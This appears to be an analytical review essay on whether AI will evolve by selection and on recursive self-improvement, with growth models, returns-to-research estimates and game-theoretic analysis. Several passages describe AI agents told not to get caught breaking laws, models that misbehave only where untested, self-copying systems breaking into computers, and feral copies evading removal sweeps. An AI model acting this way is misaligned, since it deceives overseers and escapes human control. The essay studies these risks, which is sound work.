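Faults don't provide useful variation either. A bug that crashes a program leaves it no descendants, and a bug that ships in a million identical copies adds no variety. Dyson made a stronger argument in *CODE*, a 1998 conversation with Brockman, where he said that "systems grow by symbiosis". Nobody could have engineered Windows 95 from scratch, so its makers had to assemble it from smaller pieces already known to work. Programmers combine working parts on purpose, and this is a much better source of variation than random error because each part has survived its own tests.

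In a later talk, *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, Dyson estimated that the universe of self-reproducing code was growing by five trillion bits a second, and insisted that he meant this literally. The growth was real, but it doesn't measure evolution, since much of what fills the world's disks is copies of films and photographs that people chose to save.

### Whether evolution speeds up

Lanier had written that evolution "has never found a way to be any speed but very slow". Kurzweil thought this missed the essential point that each stage of evolution produces more powerful methods for creating the next. The first steps of life took billions of years, he wrote, the main animal body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. The first human technologies then took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took only a few years.

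This argument has some merit. Sex, for example, changed how evolution itself worked by allowing useful mutations from different ancestors to meet in one animal. But the list of milestones is weaker evidence than it seems, because people remember recent events in more detail, so almost any list of important steps will bunch up towards its author's own time. Lanier had asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curves. Kurzweil replied that adding more points only made the trends clearer. But he was referring to graphs of the price and speed of computing devices, which are easy to measure, and nobody has a comparable scale for milestones as different as the first animals and the Web.

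The process also changes halfway down the list, from blind selection to human design. Kurzweil called technology "evolution continued indirectly", since a species that evolved had created it. But Tim Berners-Lee designed the Web, which did not come about through random mutations of earlier networks. Because designers can look ahead, the speed-up in the later stages is little evidence of how fast blind selection could go.

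Kurzweil agreed with Lanier about blind selection. He wrote that anyone who set up a huge evolutionary program and waited for human intelligence to emerge would get stuck. He planned instead to copy the brain's methods.

### Getting stuck

Lanier thought evolution "brilliant at optimizing, but stupid at strategizing". He wrote that it had made superb feet, fins and claws but had missed the wheel. Kurzweil answered that there are small wheel-like structures among proteins, that wheels are of little use without roads, and that evolution eventually produced a species that made both. His reply addresses the wheel example but not Lanier's broader claim that evolution is bad at strategizing.

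Selection keeps a change only if it helps now, so a population may settle on a design that no small change improves and never reach a better one that requires passing through worse versions. For example, an improvement might need two changes that are each harmful alone and each appear in one copy in a million. Selection removes copies with only one of the changes, so both must appear together, which happens in one copy in a trillion. A population of a billion would produce such a copy about once every thousand generations.

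A thousand generations take a thousand years for an animal that breeds once a year, but about 17 hours for a program that reproduces once a minute. Hendrycks stresses that what matters is the number of generations, and that AI generations could be very short. Speed helps much less when the valley is wide. If the improvement needs four such changes at once, the same programs would wait about two billion years. Lanier's claim that evolution gets stuck is therefore much stronger than his claim that it is slow.

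### Whether evolution goes up

Kurzweil saw evolution as a progression towards greater intelligence, creativity and beauty, and called this a spiritual direction. Lanier leaned towards the view of the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who argued in *Full House* (1996) that if evolution has any direction, it is towards diversity. Gould's explanation for the appearance of progress was that life began about as simple as it could be, so random change had room to move only towards greater complexity, though most living things are still bacteria.

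A simple model shows how this works. A million lineages start at the lowest possible level of complexity, and each moves one step up or down at random, except that none can go below the bottom. After 10,000 moves, the average lineage is about 80 steps up and the highest is nearly 500 steps up. Nothing has pushed them upwards, but an observer who looked only at the highest lineage at each moment would see a fairly steady climb.

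Gould's argument that evolution does not guarantee progress does not show that self-improving software would be safe. The most complex members of a population can become more complex while the typical member stays much the same, and a runaway process might need only one of them. Simple things can also do harm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple but has evolved to manipulate the behaviour of mammals.

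Lanier also argued that people who expect a superior successor species would have to recognise its superiority. He thought they were badly equipped to judge this, and cited dog shows as evidence.

### Selection for being copied

How fast a variant takes over depends only on where it starts and how much faster it spreads. Let $p_0$ be its share of the market at the start and $p_t$ its share after $t$ months, and suppose that each month its numbers grow by a factor $1+s$ relative to its rival's. Then

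$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1+s)^t.$$

A variant with 1% of the market starts at odds of 1 to 99. It has half the market when the odds are even, which takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1+s)}$$

months.

| Monthly advantage | Share after two years | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 462 months |
| 5% | 3.2% | 94 months |
| 20% | 45% | 25 months |
| 100% | Over 99.9% | 7 months |

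A variant with a 5% advantage takes over slowly at first. After two years it has only 3.2% of the market, and a regulator might reasonably ignore it. It reaches half the market after almost eight years, and 99% almost eight years after that.

The formula does not depend on the reason for the advantage. An AI assistant might spread 5% faster because it gives better answers, costs less, flatters its users or comes installed on a popular phone. Selection therefore favors any trait that leads to more copies, which may or may not include intelligence. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) bred small models that copy themselves. Selection improved only their copying, and one sterile variant that needed almost no resources to run drove its population extinct.

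The formula doesn't imply harm either. An assistant that is cheaper than its competitors and just as good would replace them by the same arithmetic, and people would be better off.

The calculation also assumes that the advantage lasts, which is a large assumption in AI. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, which Microsoft helped to spread by requiring it for certain websites and preventing users from removing it. It still lost to Google's Chrome after gaining a reputation for being slow and unsafe, and its Microsoft replacement uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Few AI models stay in use for 94 months, so a 5% advantage could matter over that period only if it belonged to something that outlasts a model, such as a training method that each release inherits. Rivals would have an incentive to copy the method, and it might then take over the market even if the company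 that introduced it did not.

### Firms and armies

Hendrycks adds an argument for harm, which the arithmetic lacks. He argues that competition among companies and armed forces will make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a thing spread at the expense of others, regardless of motive. For example, male lions that kill other males' cubs father more of their own, so genes for kindness to all cubs die out, even though the lions don't understand this effect.

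He explains the mechanism through a story he labels speculative. Companies give AI agents more and more work because they cost less than people. At first a person checks everything the agents do. After months without a correction, the checks seem wasteful, and companies that keep them fall behind. Goals become vaguer and permissions wider, until the agents hold bank accounts and can hire and fire. Some firms tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell them not to get caught. The second kind of agent can do everything the first can and a little more, so it tends to win. Agents that only appear useful may spread as well as those that are. One careful developer cannot prevent this, because less careful developers will take its customers.

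Each step is plausible, but breaking the law helps an agent only if the gains exceed the expected losses from fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Governments can change those penalties. Armies are harder to restrain, because no court can fine both sides in a war. Hendrycks acknowledges that global coordination could prevent the competition, and he proposes regulation and limits on what AI agents may do.

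### The domestication objection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this is enough to predict what will evolve. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, because dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents and some dogs have more puppies than others. But for thousands of years people have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and most breeds are now gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but then predicts selfishness, which they say is typical only of selection that nobody directs.

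One account tests for domestication by asking who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI is thoroughly domesticated, since people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. AI now does much of the work of building new models, but it still counts as domesticated under this test as long as people decide which models to keep.

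Boudry and Friederich also take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and is most Darwinian where small random changes accumulate in separate lines of descent. AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow freely from one another, so the lines do not stay separate. They add that an AI system that redesigned itself would choose its changes with foresight, so it would not undergo blind selection either.

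Domesticated machines could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed lethal machines while keeping full control of their reproduction. Breeding can also cause harm by accident, and some new varieties of potato have turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich use the potato to argue that our failure to understand the inner workings of AI is nothing new, since breeders managed for millennia without genetics. But the comparison is limited, because a poisonous potato harms only a few people before farmers stop planting it, and farmers know where it grows.

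### Who constrains the breeders?

The strength of the objection depends on how freely the breeders can choose. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, and it can express both sides of the dispute. Let $z$ measure a trait and $w$ the number of successors each individual leaves. The average value of the trait then changes from one generation to the next by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

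The covariance term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term is the average change in the trait between an individual and its successors, such as a developer's correction.

Suppose half of all AI systems break rules when they benefit from it, and their number grows by 20% with each round of releases while the number of other systems stays the same. Without correction, the rule-breakers' share rises from 50% to 54.5% in one round. If developers correct one in ten of the rule-breaking successors, the share falls to 49.1%. They need to correct about one in twelve to hold it steady. When rule-breakers are still rare, developers need to correct about one in six, because nearly all the rule-breakers' competitors are slower-growing systems.

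Hendrycks in effect assumes that rule-breaking will bring a large commercial advantage and that developers will correct it only weakly, while Boudry and Friederich assume the reverse. Lewontin's conditions hold in either case, so choosing between the two accounts requires measuring how large the advantage is and how well developers remove rule-breaking.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not erode safety, citing aviation and nuclear power, which both became much safer under commercial pressure. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the lapses exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. But aviation is a favourable case for their argument, because crashes are public and investigators can usually find the cause. Regulators can also ground every aircraft of one type, as they did with the 737 Max, though only after a second crash. Boudry and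 Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has far more uses and therefore far more ways to fail.

### The argument of 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They consider ecosystem scenarios more dangerous, but they do not think breeding is safe.

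Their main reason is that animal breeders and AI developers select for different traits. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at opening gates, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control cows. Boudry answered in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This does show that greater ability need not threaten control, but a chess program can only choose moves on a board. Developers now select agents for skill at getting past obstacles in real computer systems, and that skill could also help them get past restrictions.

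*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) adds that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they will miss rare disasters. Arithmetic supports this claim. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has less than a 10% chance of catching the failure. At a billion uses a day, the system would fail about 10,000 times daily.

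The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI system able to work out how people select it might hide its selfish aims. They argue that it would need to have such aims already, so deception cannot explain where selfishness came from. This is a good reply to the worry that an AI would scheme, but selection can also produce deceptive behaviour in models that do not intend to deceive. If some models misbehave everywhere and others only where nobody tests them, developers who discard every model that fails a test will keep the second kind and train successors from it. Boudry grants that blind evolution can produce such deception, but he thinks that laboratories notice bad behaviour and train it out of the next release. Whether they can do so depends on the quality of their tests.

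Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter it. Müller and colleagues think that this looks more like ecology than breeding, because users may select for engagement, or for skill at evading filters, whatever the original developer wanted. Boudry points out that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without any central plan, and that someone who breeds a harmful AI system still has a purpose. He is right that having many breeders does not make selection blind, but thousands of independent breeders may be unable to stop a runaway process that a single breeder in sole control could have stopped.

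### Going feral

All sides more or less agree about the danger of AI systems going feral, that is, escaping and reproducing on their own as some domestic animals do. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems which reproduced without supervision and competed for money and computing power would be a grave danger. Boudry thinks that such an escape will probably happen at some point, by accident or by malice. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. Copying alone is not evolution, because the copies must also differ in ways that they pass on, but it is the part of the process that people have so far controlled.

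Attempts to remove a feral population would favour the copies that are best at evading removal. Suppose defenders sweep the Internet regularly, and each sweep removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 90% of an evasive variant that starts as one in a thousand copies. Each sweep multiplies the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies by ten, so after three sweeps about half of the survivors are evasive. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics, and reports that the scientists therefore want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

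A resistant variant can still die out, however. If a million copies existed at the start and none multiplied between sweeps, about two would be left after three sweeps. To keep its numbers steady, the evasive variant must multiply tenfold between sweeps, while ordinary copies must multiply a hundredfold. If every copy multiplies twentyfold, the ordinary ones die out while the evasive ones double with each round. Defenders can respond by sweeping more often or by finding a method that catches the variant. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. The comparison is reassuring only as long as defenders adapt faster than the variants do, and most computer viruses could not adapt until a person rewrote them.

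Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot act on the difference between a breeder and an ecosystem until somebody turns it into measurements. Some of the quantities to measure are clear: how many copies a system makes before anyone removes it, how much the copies differ, and how much of that difference they pass on. Another is the proportion of changed copies that still work, on which Lanier's brittleness argument depends.

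## The theory of recursive self-improvement and its critics

Lanier's Darwinian opponents replied that machines could evolve, but an older argument does not depend on evolution. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

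### What the argument assumes

Spelled out, Good's argument has four premises:

1. People can build a machine that surpasses them at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing such machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Each new machine can in turn design a better one.
4. The improvements do not shrink, and the time between them does not grow, fast enough to stall the process.

Good stated the second premise and took the first for granted. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), notes that the third is implicit. Good omitted the fourth, which he needed to justify the word "unquestionably". Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some test of ability, its successor scores 150, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine then designs a better one, but none ever reaches 200. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive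 Self-Improvement* (2026), make the same point in economic terms, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input slows the loop.

The first premise, however, is stronger than the argument needs. A system that was good at AI research could start the loop even if it was bad at law or poetry. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that feed back into AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term.

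### A designer instead of a population

Blind selection needs many variants and many generations because it has no way to identify in advance which changes will work. Deliberate design can work with one system and one successor, since a programmer who understands why a program needs four changes at once can write them in an afternoon, test them on a copy and discard the copy if it fails.

A designer also keeps whatever scores well on the designer's tests, whether or not it would spread by itself. So Hendrycks's reasons for expecting selfish machines do not apply to a machine that designs its successor, though a mistake in the tests would carry over to every later generation. Brittle code still matters, mainly because each change takes more checking.

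The contrast is not absolute, because researchers also make discoveries by trying many things. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after a single prompt with no real detail. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated all kinds of changes, apparently with some success. Conitzer did none of the work himself. The new model was far weaker than the system that built it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power a customer gets.

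### When growth speeds up

Let $A$ measure the capability of an AI system that works on its own improvement. The simplest model of Good's argument makes the speed of improvement depend on a power of $A$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p.$$

The constant $k$ sets the pace, and $p$ measures how much a more capable system speeds up the work. When $A$ doubles, improvement becomes $2^p$ times as fast. But the next doubling requires twice as large an increase in $A$, so it takes $2^{1-p}$ times as long as the last one. Suppose the first doubling takes a year.

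| $p$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | The tenth doubling takes | All ten take | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 3.5 years | 20 years | Growth continues, ever more slowly |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years | One doubling a year for ever |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | Infinite capability after 7.7 years |

The last figure is the total length of infinitely many doublings, each shorter than the one before: $1 + 0.87 + 0.87^2 + \dots \approx 7.7$. Only the curve with $p$ above 1 is an intelligence explosion in the sense that each doubling is faster than the last. The others can still change the world, since ten doublings multiply capability by 1,024 in every row.

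To explain where $p$ comes from, economists borrow a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ its basic productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent $\beta$ is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down. But suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and $A$ measures how efficiently it uses them. Then doubling $A$ doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$, and

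$$p = 1 + \lambda - \beta.$$

Growth therefore accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, called the returns to research, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough extra AI labour for the next. For example, with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, returns are 1.5 and $p$ is 1.2. Swapping the two exponents lowers returns to 0.67 and $p$ to 0.8.

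### Where the curve breaks

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, as it does in the model. The chips, the training data or the limitations of the starting system could cap it. Growth may fall behind the model before then, because each round of improvement takes some minimum time. In the example with $p = 1.2$, capability has risen about 260,000-fold after about seven years, and from then on it must double more than once a month to keep up with the model's curve. If training a new model takes at least a month and at most doubles capability, growth falls below the curve at that point.

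Ord proves a more general result for loops that run in separate steps. Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the steps shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into that time. The gain per step hardly matters, since even a fixed gain would be enough. He thinks steps are very unlikely to shorten this quickly in practice. Rewriting the program that wraps around a model may take seconds, but designing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

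This is little comfort, because growth in the example would still settle at one doubling a month, or 4,096-fold a year. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, because society would then face a decade of progress every year.

Early results cannot show which curve a process is following. If the first doubling takes one year, the first two together take 1.9 years when $p$ is 1.2 and 2.1 years when it is 0.8. An error in measuring capability could hide that difference. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving systems, warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. Ord goes further and argues that no finite amount of data can identify the curve without strong assumptions about its shape.

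### Estimates of the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known case for high returns in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered a world in which AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Drawing on several studies, they estimated that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every six months. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put returns above 1.

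Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculated returns from two growth rates. Each year, AI models were becoming about 2.5 times as efficient at running a fixed task, and research staff at the leading laboratories were growing about 2.4-fold. Since the two rates nearly match, returns come out close to 1. He compared this result with Forethought's range and with estimates by Davidson and Thomas Houlden for computer vision, by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess, and by Ho and Whitfill (2025) in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

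| Source | Software studied | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

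Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. Ho and Whitfill explain why more of the same work will not narrow these ranges much. Researchers can measure research effort by counting published papers on language models, but this misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that every large language model now uses. Counting staff and chips at the laboratories instead misses academic research. Ho and Whitfill also point out that Jones built his model for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply research many times over.

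Tadepalli objects to the model itself. If only the quantity of labour matters, enough first-year computing students could match the researcher who led the first GPT models, which he finds implausible. He therefore separates efficiency from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If AI does 90% of the work instantly but people must still do the other 10%, research can become at most ten times as fast. If AI can do every task but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work.

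His estimate for the returns on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold, though its range also extends below 1. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for his inputs. His firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. The simulations leave out experiments, which also use computing power.

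### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. If a laboratory had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to test their ideas.

How much this matters depends on whether thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. It is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of computing power to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power. A common formula for research output $F$, with computing power $K$ and labour $L$, is

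$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on computing power. Suppose the two inputs start out equal with equal weights, and research labour then grows 1,000-fold while computing power stays the same.

| $\sigma$ | Meaning | Research output rises |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power | Hardly at all |
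| 0.5 | Thought is a poor substitute for experiments | 2-fold |
| 1 | The borderline case | 32-fold |
| 2 | Thought is a good substitute for experiments | 266-fold |

If $\sigma$ is 0.5, even infinite labour could at most double output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when $\sigma$ is below 1, better software alone can cause an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. They consider this implausible because a fixed team of people could then cause an explosion too. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the bottleneck does not prevent an explosion, and the outcome depends on the returns to research.

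They estimated $\sigma$ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek did between 2014 and 2024, as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. In one version of the model, $\sigma$ was 2.58, which would make thought an excellent substitute for computing power. In the other, it was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make thought no substitute at all.

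One version counts raw computing power as an input, and its price fell. The other counts experiments nearly as large as the biggest current models, and those experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones.

The available data cannot settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every firm used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong.

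Ho and Whitfill considered the borderline case, $\sigma = 1$. Laboratories spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power, so in this case extra labour has only a third of the effect it would have if it were the only input. That divides the returns to research by three and puts all their central estimates below 1. The correction is larger than most of the differences between the estimates in the earlier table.

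Forethought replies that algorithmic improvements also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This is true for experiments of a fixed size, but if researchers use the same improvements to build more capable models, the relevant experiments also grow, and the number a laboratory can run stays the same. AI researchers could still ease the bottleneck by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If a trial at a thousandth of full scale were a reliable guide, a laboratory could run 1,000 useful experiments with the computing power needed for one at full scale. Ho and Whitfill propose testing such questions directly, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover.

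Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid these details by asking how much the next improvement in AI would have to help. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, as a survey of Anthropic's engineers would suggest, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the true value even further below 15%, but they also think the benefit per point is rising.

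### Limits on self-modification

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, attacked a version of Good's argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had written the speed of improvement as effort divided by recalcitrance, meaning a system's resistance to improvement:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}.$$

If the effort $O$ grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence $I$ and recalcitrance $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall pointed out that a machine might use up the easy improvements first. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the growth in effort and intelligence grows only linearly, which means $p$ in the growth model drops from 1 to 0.

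He then asked how far a machine could improve its predictions by changing only itself. He treated it as a Bayesian reasoner, which gives each hypothesis $H$ a prior probability and revises it in the light of data $D$:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

A machine that reasons by Bayesian inference can make its calculations more accurate, but only until they are exact. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its prior by reasoning, because the prior is by definition whatever it did not learn from data. It can get better data only by interacting with the world. Benthall concluded that a self-improving machine would mostly need hardware and data, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data.

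The limits are real, but their existence doesn't show how far current systems are from reaching them. Exact Bayesian calculation is impractical for almost any realistic problem, so working systems rely on approximations and may have much room to improve. According to OpenAI figures that Forethought cites, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition program to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and none of the reduction came from better chips.

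Benthall's treatment of the prior is also less restrictive than it sounds. An AI system that runs experiments on network designs can give its successor better starting assumptions. Benthall would count the experiments as data, but the successor would still be better. In some fields, computing power is all a system needs to generate data. Chess programs learn by playing themselves, and a proof-checking program can mark any number of attempts.

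Benthall's argument is strongest for questions that can only be answered by waiting. Self-modification cannot reveal what a drug does over decades, as an Anthropic essay that Conitzer quotes concedes. This limits what a fast-improving system could learn about medicine, but results in AI research come much sooner. Benthall himself said his argument was not decisive.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad took up the missing fourth premise in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), arguing that the claim of long-term accelerating growth is unusual and needs strong evidence. He gave reasons to expect the opposite: good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and hardware will meet physical limits. He added that enormous increases in computing power had produced only steady, roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess. *AI Governance Should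 Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys such criticisms and places him among those who find the assumption of rapidly accelerating growth poorly supported.

His evidence about ideas came partly from computer chips. Doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Returns were still roughly 5, well above 1, because chip density doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled about four times. They would be lower if the calculation included the rising cost of factories. Even so, the growth model already includes diminishing returns as $\beta$, and they prevent acceleration only if they outweigh the extra labour that better AI supplies.

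Progress in chess can look steady or exponential, depending on the scale. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale measures how much a better system helps with research, which is what matters for the argument about recursive self-improvement.

Thorstad's point about slow steps holds up better. Suppose AI speeds up one part of building a model but not another, and the total time is the sum of the two. Once the fast part takes almost no time, speeding it up further achieves little. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Their example is a low-level program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so it can at most double in speed. A real acceleration could therefore last for several generations and then stop. Thorstad is also right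 about the burden of proof, at least for anyone who shares Good's certainty. The estimates of returns published since then make an explosion plausible, but not the default expectation.

### One project or the whole economy

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the same question on the blog Overcoming Bias with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might go from obscurity to overwhelming superiority within weeks or even hours. He argued that people had improved their tools and institutions for millennia without being able to redesign their own brains, but that an AI system could redesign itself.

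Hanson expected progress to come from a great many small innovations across firms that trade with and copy one another. He argued that no team had ever outgrown the rest of the world by keeping its improvements to itself. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The tools were excellent, but other people's companies made fortunes from them. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak to count because the tools did not make his engineers smarter.

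Hanson has been more accurate than Yudkowsky about how AI would arrive. Its development took enormous investment and involved several competitors, who have stayed within months of each other and learned from each other's methods. Yudkowsky was more accurate about the kind of system that would result. Hanson expected a capable system to need a huge stock of knowledge assembled piece by piece, but a general training method produced systems that could write software, prove theorems and do research. AI also now helps to redesign the system that does the improving, which Engelbart's tools could not do.

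Their disagreement about a single winner remains open because it concerns a loop that runs mostly without people. A six-month lead is normally six months of progress, but if AI made research ten times as fast, it would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Hanson's side can answer that the second-place laboratory would speed up too, and that ideas leak. How long the lead lasts then depends on secrecy and access to chips, which the growth model leaves out.

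### From speed to loss of control

None of this implies that people would lose control unless a rapidly improving AI system would also do things that people had not chosen and could not stop. Good saw the need for a further premise. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit this condition, but an extract on Bookmate from a later book includes it.

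Benthall lists several of Bostrom's claims that the premise contains. One is that almost any intelligent system will try to become more intelligent, because that helps with most goals. Another is that its goals are unlikely to match human values, and a third is that a sufficiently superior system could dominate the world. Any of these could be false even if the growth model were right. For example, a system in a laboratory could improve itself very quickly but still stop whenever somebody turned off the power.

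However, the faster systems can improve themselves, the more progress a company gives up by keeping control of them. If a system can produce a successor every month and a proper safety review takes three months, a company that waits for each review before starting the next successor gets three generations a year instead of twelve. Conitzer expects that people might formally stay in charge but stop understanding what they approve, and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge who has to decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. Ord adds that one untrustworthy system in the chain could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

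Some researchers hope to use AI for the checking too. Conitzer thinks this help is worthwhile, but he considers it almost a contradiction in terms to hand over all the work of aligning AI with human aims. People would still have to align the system that took over the work, and they would have to get that right without its help.

### Whether to start

A laboratory that waits for reviews may lose to one that does not, so the decision to start depends on what others will do. Conitzer analysed this decision as a game in which two parties, such as companies or countries, each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage $d$ to both parties. If both start, the damage may be $2d$, or still $d$ if either process would cause the same catastrophe.

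| $d$ | Does the damage add up? | One starts: starter, other | Both start: each | Best choice for each party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 3/4, −1/4 | 1/2 | Start |
| 3/4 | Yes | 1/4, −3/4 | −1/2 | Start, though both would prefer that neither did |
| 3/2 | Yes | −1/2, −3/2 | −2 | Do not start |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2, −3/2 | −1/2 | Do whatever the other does |

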